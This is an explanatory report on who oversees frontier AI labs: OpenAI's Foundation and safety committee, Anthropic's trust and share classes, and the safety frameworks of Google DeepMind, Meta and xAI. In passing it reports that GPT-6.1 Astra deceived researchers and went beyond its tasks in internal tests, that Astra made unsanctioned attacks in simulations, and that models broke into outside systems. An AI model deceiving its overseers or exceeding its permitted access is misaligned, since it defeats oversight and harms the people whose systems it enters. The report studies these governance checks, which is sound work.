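OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified any such safeguards in 2025, and expected to update the framework before a model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Later that month it promised to update the framework, and on 28 August it restarted its large training run. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as the company's first model at the Critical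 level.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards when it needed them, and that the framework was still the April 2025 version just before the launch. OpenAI can reply that it treated an uncertain result as a warning, stopped the work that fell short and put new controls in place before restarting the big run. Both accounts are fair. OpenAI slowed down considerably, but the rule called for a halt, and some Astra work continued throughout. Management also wrote the new standard and judged that the company had met it. Changes to the framework follow the ordinary process, in which the SAG recommends and management decides. The Foundation can stop a model under these rules, but it has no stated right to approve them.

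Since May 2026 OpenAI has had a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in view | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
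| Risks | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Adds nuclear and radiological risks, harmful manipulation and a broader category of loss of control |
| Models | Released models, significant internal agents and, at the Critical level, models in development | Mainly released models, and internal ones in some cases |
| Top level of cyber capability | Halt development until safeguards are specified | No rule to halt development |
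| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" arrange it if it judges it warranted, and when it is available and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek it |
| Penalty for a breach | None attached | Up to $1 million per violation in California |

The newer document covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk. The older one's promise of outside testing was so heavily qualified that little has been lost there. The important difference is in the rules on development and internal use. OpenAI's promise to halt work on a Critical model is in the document that carries no penalty. The break-in happened during internal testing, which the other document covers only in part.

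When OpenAI published the new framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework was still the basis of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. It said the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. A company has an obvious reason to promise regulators no more than it must, but this leaves the Foundation as the main body in a position to hold OpenAI to the stricter rules in the Preparedness Framework.

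Who does the testing is also disputed. OpenAI's Preparedness team evaluated whether its models could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. According to *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had folded the team into other groups during a reorganisation ahead of its stock market listing. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from October 2026, counts it as the fourth safety team that OpenAI has dissolved in about two years and dates the change to just before the break-in, though that timing is unconfirmed.

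Moving specialists into other groups doesn't necessarily end their work, and OpenAI was still classifying models under the framework in September. But the SSC depends on their reports, and specialists can more easily insist on an unwelcome finding when they work as a team with its own leader than when they are spread among groups with products to ship.

### Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. He does not sit on the company's board, so his appointment met the requirement for a second Foundation-only director about six weeks before the deadline.

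Christiano is an unusual choice of board member for a company preparing to sell shares. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, stressing that these estimates were subjective. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and asked the world to judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

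He brings the committee expertise and a public position that he could not easily abandon. If he resigned because he thought OpenAI was ignoring the SSC, it would make the news. But he is only one member, and he joined after GPT-6 Astra's release. In 2024, the committee included Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If they are all still members and nobody else has joined, three of its five members also sit on the company's board.

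### The model OpenAI withheld

Less than three weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in OpenAI's internal tests.

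OpenAI made the decision itself, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained it. It is less clear who inside OpenAI made it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes it as "seemingly unilateral" and credits neither Altman nor the SSC. Under the Preparedness Framework, the choice belongs to the chief executive or a delegate unless the Foundation intervenes, so management probably made it. If the SSC had ordered it, OpenAI would also have had good reason to say so, because the order would have been the best proof yet that the SSC's oversight works. But the SSC may have asked questions that led management to the same answer, as Kolter testified it had done before.

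Whoever made the decision, the cancellation is evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch over safety. It came the day before the company's developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. The case also fits the SSC's widest power, the right to stop a model that OpenAI's thresholds would allow, because those thresholds measure dangerous capabilities and GPT-6.1 Astra instead did badly on tests of whether it stays within its instructions.

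OpenAI's standard for withholding a model is harder to assess, because outsiders can't see why it judged GPT-6 Astra acceptable to release but not its successor. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra, which was already released, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than the company's earlier models. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made".

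### The same people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain calls this overlap one of the main obstacles to independent oversight. If the SSC halted a release and the company went ahead anyway, the Foundation could sue under the contract or replace the company's directors. But most of the people voting on either step would be the directors who had just let the release proceed.

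The overlap helps the Foundation's directors know the business and lets them fire the chief executive directly, as company directors. On both boards, they must consider only the mission when they decide safety issues. But they also decide which issues count as safety issues, and many have commercial reasons to want OpenAI to do well. Before Christiano joined, six of the ten directors had business ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. The six include the chair, Bret Taylor, whose company Sierra builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and two bank executives who joined in July 2026 and whose companies are OpenAI customers. The company's board decides which of its members count as independent.

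The Foundation also gains when the company grows. Its stake is worth nearly $200 billion, and it will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. None of this money goes to the directors personally, but it would pay for the Foundation's charitable work, and a long halt would put some of the money at risk.

The coalition's second complaint is about staff. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to work on grantmaking. At the trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

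If the committee has no staff, it is because the Foundation has not insisted on any, and this would be easy to fix. The memorandum obliges the company to provide the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any dispute about what is reasonable. The Foundation also planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, so it could afford to hire its own analysts, independent of the company's management.

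Most of what OpenAI has said on these points predates the September criticism. Kolter's testimony partly answers the charge that the committee is a rubber stamp, and Taylor's in effect argues that safety work belongs where the models are. Since the criticism, OpenAI has added Christiano and, in November 2026, begun a pilot that places assessors from four outside organisations inside the company, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The boards still overlap, and it is still unclear what "safety and security" covers, though OpenAI could settle that question by publishing the contract.

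The company could also answer in its first public report on progress towards its mission. The memorandum requires a report at least every year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by September, and it is unclear whether it has since. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to cover what the SSC knew before the break-in, when it has used its powers and what resources it has. The memorandum doesn't require any of that detail, so OpenAI could comply with a report that mostly describes its charitable grants.

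### What a stock market listing would change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to go public, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In August, OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

A listing need not weaken the Foundation's legal control. The power to appoint directors comes with the Class N stock, and selling ordinary shares to the public does not dilute it. The company generally needs the Foundation's written approval to create other stock that votes on directors. It also needs the Foundation's approval to amend the part of its certificate of incorporation that contains the mission and the mission-only rule. But these protections last only as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N stock, and the California Attorney General accepted that the Foundation's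 board may give it up. Nine of that board's members are also directors of the company. Giving up the stock would presumably count as a change of control, so California would get 21 days' notice and could go to court.

The SSC's approval right is less secure because it rests on a contract that the Foundation and the company can amend between themselves. OpenAI must promptly send California any material amendment and give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the state has no right to refuse them. Companies that list in the United States normally have to publish their important contracts, so outsiders may first learn what the committee can approve from OpenAI's prospectus.

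New shareholders would also make directors easier to remove. If the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 15%, a removal it opposed would need about 78% of the other shares instead of 90%. Shareholders still could not choose the replacements, but they could remove a third of the board within a year, and a director who had just voted to halt a profitable model would be an obvious target. Kolter and Christiano could not be removed this way because they do not sit on the company's board.

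## Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's co-founders control most of the shareholder vote, while a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of its directors. Two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the business as chief executive and president. The trustees can replace most of the directors who supervise the Amodeis, but the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support. The founders gained their extra votes when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, three years after the trust was created.

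### The design of 2023

Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of a public benefit corporation. Anthropic argued in 2023 that such directors were therefore allowed to consider the public but had too little reason to do so. It responded by creating an unusual stockholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members would choose directors and gain nothing from a higher share price. Anthropic had put an earlier version of the plan into its investment documents in 2021 and looked for weaknesses in it over the next two years.

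Morley, Berger and Simmerman designed and drafted the mechanics of the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, and they describe them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust received a class of shares, Class T, that at first let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It phased in this power because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure and thought a young company worked best with few people to consult.

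The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen their successors since. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, who can argue against a candidate but have no veto. Each term lasts one year, and the trustees decide whether to reappoint one another, so a lone dissenter has less protection than a long fixed term would give.

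Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance profit against its mission and the interests of the people it affects. The company can go to court to enforce that duty, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for members of the public. Two attorneys general oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, but Anthropic was never a charity and did not need their consent.

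The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to their task. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid work clearly out of proportion to its benefit. Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme risks, for instance by ensuring that its leaders had reason to test models for catastrophic dangers before racing to market. It didn't expect them to get involved in ordinary commercial strategy.

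A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an untested structure, and said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. The trustees could also agree on changes with the stockholders, or with the company's directors until the trust gained the right to elect most of them. That limit kept the trustees from picking directors who would agree to expand the trust's powers.

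### Five classes of stock

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. It expected to net about $117 billion from the public offering and a concurrent private sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with US regulators before the offering, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
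|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

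The founders had no extra votes before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to insulate them from outside shareholders. The resulting share structure goes further on most questions. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a warning in the filing that buyers of Class A stock usually cannot change the result of a shareholder vote.

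Class N shares resolve an older worry that Amazon and Google might together own enough stock to abolish the trust. After the listing, Amazon had 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but these shares carry no general vote. If either company sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain a vote. However, Class A can never have more than 49.9% of the total vote, however many shares there are.

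These companies have other kinds of leverage. Google, AMD and Broadcom all supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and all three bought stock in the private sale. A supplier that can withhold something Anthropic can't do without has no obvious need for a vote. The suppliers' contracts also set out when Anthropic can draw on the financing they have promised, or what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner points out that having these contract rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

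### How the founders vote

Shareholders elect three of Anthropic's seven directors in the general vote. Before the listing, common stockholders chose Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock chose the third, Yasmin Razavi. The founders' Class F share now carries a majority of the vote for all three seats. Outside investors have therefore lost the only seat they controlled, which Anthropic created in 2023 to give them a voice on the board.

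The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote, so they win even if every outside investor with Class A stock votes against them. Class A stock carries the other 49.9%, and outside investors control less than that because the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Selling or issuing more Class A stock doesn't affect the founders' majority, since it only divides the same 49.9% among more shares.

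*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) names the seven founders who control the Class F share: the two Amodeis, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. When fewer than four of the seven agree on how to vote, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 70% of Class A votes favour a proposal, so do 70% of Class F votes, and the proposal passes with 70% overall. Public shareholders then decide the matter, unless the founders' own Class A shares tip the balance.

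A deadlock is unlikely while all seven founders vote, because at least four will always agree on a yes-or-no question. It becomes more likely if one abstains or leaves, since the remaining six can split evenly. Four founders acting together control a majority of the general vote. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, an eighth co-founder, is not in the group, although Anthropic told the outlet it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

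The founders have a great deal of money at stake, which is the biggest difference between them and the trustees. At the offer price of $83, 240 million shares were worth nearly $20 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of his or her stake, which would still leave about $4 billion. The gifts would not reduce the founders' control, because the vote comes from the Class F share.

Their special vote ends when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days, so at least five must leave first. After that, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. About a third of the board would be up for election each year, which makes a quick takeover harder. The trust would still choose four directors, and no other shareholder would have a guaranteed majority of the general vote,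 so the trustees would probably be the most powerful people in the structure.

### Who can overrule the trust

The supermajority needed to change the trust without its consent has changed several times. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated check of the claim that stockholders needed 75% of the voting power, found that this was only one of two routes and applied only until November 2024. From then on, the general threshold was 85%, with an alternative that included the votes of 75% of the founders' voting common stock. Under the 85% rule, holders of just over 15% of the votes could block a change by withholding their support, but the alternative already gave the founders a special role in changing the trust.

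By the autumn of 2026 the charter had changed again. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the September version that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. The writer inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Fortune (2026) had in June described a supermajority of investors as having a "kill switch", so the power probably still existed but was no longer publicly visible.

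The listing lets a different alliance, the founders backed by employees, overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the S-1 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. This would explain why Anthropic gave its staff Class E stock, which carries no economic rights and gives them a vote only on certain limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections.

The older percentages don't describe this rule, since they counted the votes of share classes that the listing rearranged, but they help show how far the balance of voting power has moved. If an 85% threshold applied to today's general vote, the founders would start with 50.1% and need about 70% of the Class A votes to reach it. With a 75% threshold, they would need half. Outside investors could not reach either threshold without the founders, even if they all agreed.

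So investors who want more profit can no longer threaten the trust by themselves, which was the main fear in 2023. The danger now comes from the people the trust's directors are supposed to supervise. They need employees' support, which would be hard to get if the trustees had acted over a danger that staff could see for themselves. But at OpenAI in 2023, about 97% of employees signed a letter supporting the chief executive whom the board had fired. Support that broad at Anthropic would meet almost any threshold for overruling the trust. Anthropic's founders and employees could also do this lawfully while staying at work, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to defeat their board.

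Still, the employees' vote matters in a less dramatic dispute. If the founders found the trust's directors inconvenient, they couldn't quietly rewrite the trust's powers. They would first have to explain the change to thousands of people, some of whom might talk to the press.

### One empty seat

The trust's directors lost their four-to-three majority on Anthropic's board when Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026. By early October, loops reported, the trustees had not replaced him, which left three directors elected by the trust and three others. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have settled a disagreement between the two groups over a model release.

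The conflict rule would presumably have kept Amodei from breaking a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would still have left him in his job. With one seat empty, the trust's directors could not outvote the other three on an ordinary business decision, and they could not fire Amodei without persuading at least one of the three.

Kreps also left only weeks after the trust had secured its majority. In April 2026, Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. That gave the trust four directors, the others being Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Donald Trump. Anthropic had promised the majority in 2023, and it arrived within the four-year limit. After Kreps left, the seat stayed empty through a summer in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems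 and the company prepared to go public.

Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing. If it kept the chief executive's casting vote, a single vacancy would still have the same effect. Filling the seat would fix this, and for most seats only the trustees need to act. However, Zinner reports that one of the trust's four choices now needs an additional approval. If that seat fell empty, whoever gives the approval could keep the board tied by withholding it.

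In October 2026, two of the trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee, and a third, Hastings, was the lead independent director. But Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on the nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to leave nominations to independent directors, which is meant to keep executives at a distance from these decisions. It exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of the board. The trustees must also notify this committee before they appoint a new trustee, so Amodei has time to object to people who will choose her supervisors, though she cannot veto them.

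### The trustees

Anthropic's first five trustees were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson, then at the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Shah, the chair, is the only one still serving. At least nine people have held the five seats in just over three years.

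Turnover on this scale gives trustees less time to learn how the company works, and they must rely more on what its executives tell them. It isn't proof of trouble, though. When Robinson left, he said he had been "impressed" that Anthropic had kept its commitment to safety as it grew.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's departure raises the hardest question. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The move shows that a trustee can go to work for the people the trust is meant to check, though it doesn't show that Cuéllar had been lenient as a trustee. The trust's design keeps trustees from owning a stake in Anthropic, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job there still has a financial interest. Banning trustees from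 joining the company for a few years after they leave the trust would remove the temptation with few drawbacks.

His exit left three trustees and two empty seats in the last months before the listing. The trustees appoint new members by majority vote, so two people could have chosen the next trustee if that means a majority of those serving. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, filled one of the vacancies in October, and the other was still open when Anthropic published its final prospectus. With four trustees, the trust could have tied votes when Anthropic went public, as the board could earlier in the year.

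The trustees were also slow to elect directors. Anthropic said the trust's forerunner was due to elect its first director in 2023, but Kreps, the trust's first choice, did not join the board until 2024, two years before he left in May 2026. The trustees may have been taking care over a few important choices. That was easier to defend in 2023, when a vacancy left the trust without one vote out of five, than in 2026, when it left the trust without its majority.

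### What the trustees could do about a dangerous model

Critics have argued from the start that the trust might be powerless, because its terms were secret and stockholders could change them. More recently, critics have argued that it has power but is the wrong kind of body. Mowshowitz calls it a good governance body and "not an AI safety body".

The trustees' backgrounds support his view. Shah works in global health, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke was chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Stubbs is a physicist. None is a specialist in AI safety, although the S-1 still lists that field first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have. That description was more accurate in 2023, when Christiano was a trustee.

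In the trust's defence, its main task is to choose directors, and someone who has run a central bank through a financial crisis may judge directors better than an alignment researcher would. Stubbs has spent a career weighing scientific evidence and belongs to JASON, a group that advises the US government on defence and technology. The trustees can also ask Anthropic for resources, which could presumably include technical advice. This defence is persuasive for appointments, but less so for the one decision about models that Anthropic's safety framework gives the trustees, which is whether to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on the dangers posed by rivals' models. That decision requires technical judgement, which the trustees could most easily get from Anthropic's own staff.

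Sources disagree about how much more the trustees can do. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, described the trust as able to block important decisions under undisclosed terms. A few days later, the S-1 stated that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to Popular AI. Both accounts can be true if the trust blocks decisions mainly through the directors it elects. Some actions also require advance notice to the trust, and loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to speak to their directors, or replace them, before the action goes ahead.

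If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they considered dangerous, they could advise the company against it. If the chief executive went ahead anyway, they could ask the directors they elected to stop the release, and replace any who refused. Four directors acting together could then order a halt or fire the chief executive. Each of these steps takes time, and any new directors would have to make a decision worth billions of dollars in their first week. Meanwhile, the founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release directly, without these steps.

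Anthropic's trustees do have one advantage over that committee. They are separate from the company's board, while most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are meant to control. An Anthropic trustee who wants to remove a director doesn't have to vote against a decision he or she helped make.

It is also uncertain whether management would bring a decision about a dangerous release to the board in time. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on such a decision. Delaware law gives the directors authority over it anyway, but they may lack a rule that obliges management to consult them before the launch. Anthropic could adopt such a rule without changing the founders' votes or the trust.

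Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and said the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The only real proof of independence would be a decision that management opposed. So far, the trust's public record consists mostly of appointments that Anthropic's leaders welcomed, which would also be expected if the trustees and founders simply agreed.

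Better access to the documents would settle some of these arguments. The company's charter, prospectus and safety framework are public, but in early October 2026 the trust agreement, voting agreement and investors' rights agreement were not. The voting agreement may matter most, because loops thought it could oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If it does, the trust has less freedom in filling some of its four seats than it appears to have. loops urged Anthropic to publish the trust and voting agreements at once, and thought the listing process might make them public.

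### The training delay of November 2026

Only 11 days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced a training delay of at least six weeks, a pause in launches and a 14-day wait before using new models in AI research. He presented all three as the company's own choices.

Management had the authority to do all of this. The trust doesn't set strategy, which includes training schedules. The board could have ordered a delay, and the directors or trustees may have encouraged one in private. But the announcement is only evidence that Amodei was willing to act, and it doesn't show that anyone could have made him.

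The founders' control may have made the decision to delay easier. Anthropic had just sold tens of billions of dollars in shares to investors who could reasonably expect it to keep building better models as fast as possible. Under ordinary voting rules, unhappy investors could have campaigned to replace directors at the next annual meeting, but at Anthropic they could only complain or sell their shares. The delay is therefore a point in favour of giving founders extra votes, provided the founders are the ones who want to be careful.

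The delay also carried some commercial risk. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments, mostly for computing, falling due in the 12 months from the end of September, an average of about $8 billion every six weeks. The company can use the chips for other work, so the delay did not waste that money. But it must pay whether or not it releases a new model, and a pause of many months would be far harder to afford.

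Five weeks earlier, the company had sounded less willing to act. Mowshowitz took the S-1 to mean that, apart from hosting outside evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI, which is the research that the 14-day wait delays. Either the filing understated what Amodei was prepared to do, or he changed his mind. In both cases, a small group of people could change the company's course within weeks, this time toward caution.

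Unless the directors have required the pause, Amodei can restart training as quickly as he stopped it, and on the same authority. The board could turn his decision into a check by requiring its own approval before training resumes, based on a written account of what the six-week pause achieved. Four directors could pass such a rule, and the trust has the right to elect four.

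## What checks exist where one owner or parent company has control?

At Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the lab belongs to a company whose founders control the shareholder vote through special shares. No trust or nonprofit chooses any of the directors, and the company's own staff decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Courts and governments can intervene, but none of the three companies' safety frameworks lets an outsider block a release. Google tried more than once to set up an outside check, and came closest of the three.

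### Google's failed ethics bodies

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014. DeepMind's founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a confidential agreement would give the board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Google never published the members' names. Journalists who later spoke to people involved describe a single meeting, in 2015, at the offices of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk was one of the outsiders who attended, and later that year he co-founded a rival lab, OpenAI. Google never publicly explained what became of the board, so it is unclear whether anyone formally ended it.

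In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outside experts who were to meet four times that year and advise the company on its use of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member declined his seat. The council's role was only advisory, and Google could dissolve it at will. It did so nine days after the announcement, before the council had met.

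Meanwhile, DeepMind's founders were negotiating for legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had asked for a structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. It owned DeepMind and paid for its research, so the founders had little to bargain with. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, which made a separation even harder.

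The founders had their best chance to secure checks on the parent company in 2014, before they sold. By 2021, no outsider seems to have been able to enforce whatever they had obtained.

### Who decides at Google DeepMind

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, have long held a narrow majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, through shares that carry ten votes each. They hold this majority together, and neither has one alone. They leave running the company to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

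Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. "The appropriate governance function" must accept the safety case before the company releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk work such as automating AI research. Staff can keep developing the model in the meantime.

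The framework does not identify that governance function, and its section on governance structure is three sentences long. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin". Google's report on responsible AI (2026) adds that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and that a separate AGI Futures Council brings together senior managers and Alphabet directors. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's rating of AI companies, still found it unclear which body could halt a release independently of the executives.

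Google DeepMind may have outsiders help with testing when it thinks that is appropriate. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to tell the relevant authorities, but this doesn't give them a right to be informed.

### Who decides at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chair and chief executive, holds about 60% of its votes. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, puts two employees, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, in charge of dangerous capabilities. Together they assign each model a risk level, which determines the protections it needs. After further testing, they decide whether the remaining risk is low enough.

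The framework is inconsistent about who makes the final decision. One passage allows either official to approve a release, while another requires the chief AI officer's approval. The director works under the chief AI officer, so a director who objected would probably be overruled unless Zuckerberg agreed with the director.

Meta hired Alexandr Wang to lead its advanced AI work in 2025, when it paid more than $14 billion for a 49% stake in his company, Scale AI. Wang now drives Meta's decisions on AI, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*. Meta's rules are clearer than Google DeepMind's because they identify a responsible official, but that official is also under pressure to deliver competitive models.

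Meta's board oversees compliance, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that it had no power over deployment decisions. Meta's outside Oversight Board can overturn the company's decisions about posts but has no such power over its AI models.

### How xAI lost its public purpose

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. According to The Decoder, this status required an annual assessment by an outsider and a public report on the company's impact. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. CNBC discovered the change and reported it in August 2025, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation as late as May 2025.

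xAI bought Musk's social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed for its stock market listing, describes both deals as transactions between companies under common control. Musk was effectively on both sides. The D&O Diary (2026) adds that the SpaceX deal involved two new companies in Nevada, whose law is comparatively friendly to management.

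Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes in May 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Under the structure planned for the listing, his Class B shares elect a majority of the directors, and only Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Overseers of investment funds complained in a letter, described by Fortune (2026), that Musk could therefore be fired only if he voted against himself. SpaceX, like Anthropic, can also use stock exchange exemptions for controlled companies.

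xAI's public purpose had ended almost two years before the merger. The merger made xAI part of SpaceX, a larger company that must publish more about its finances and risks once its shares are listed. Investors will then learn more about xAI but gain no real power over it. SpaceX's directors owe their seats to Musk, and they also have rockets and satellites to oversee.

xAI's safety framework leaves the decision-maker out altogether. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) promises to proceed with a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", but names no person or body to determine this. In August 2025 xAI (2025) had described its framework as outlining quantitative thresholds for risk. The newer version refers to thresholds but gives no figures. If xAI released a dangerous model, an outsider could not tell from the framework whether anyone had broken a rule.

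### Do labs with shared control behave more safely?

Two published assessments allow a rough comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored what 12 companies had committed to in writing by late 2025. It used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

The Future of Life Institute assesses a wider range of company practices. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. These include safety tests, incidents, research and whistleblowing policies. The institute averaged the experts' grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

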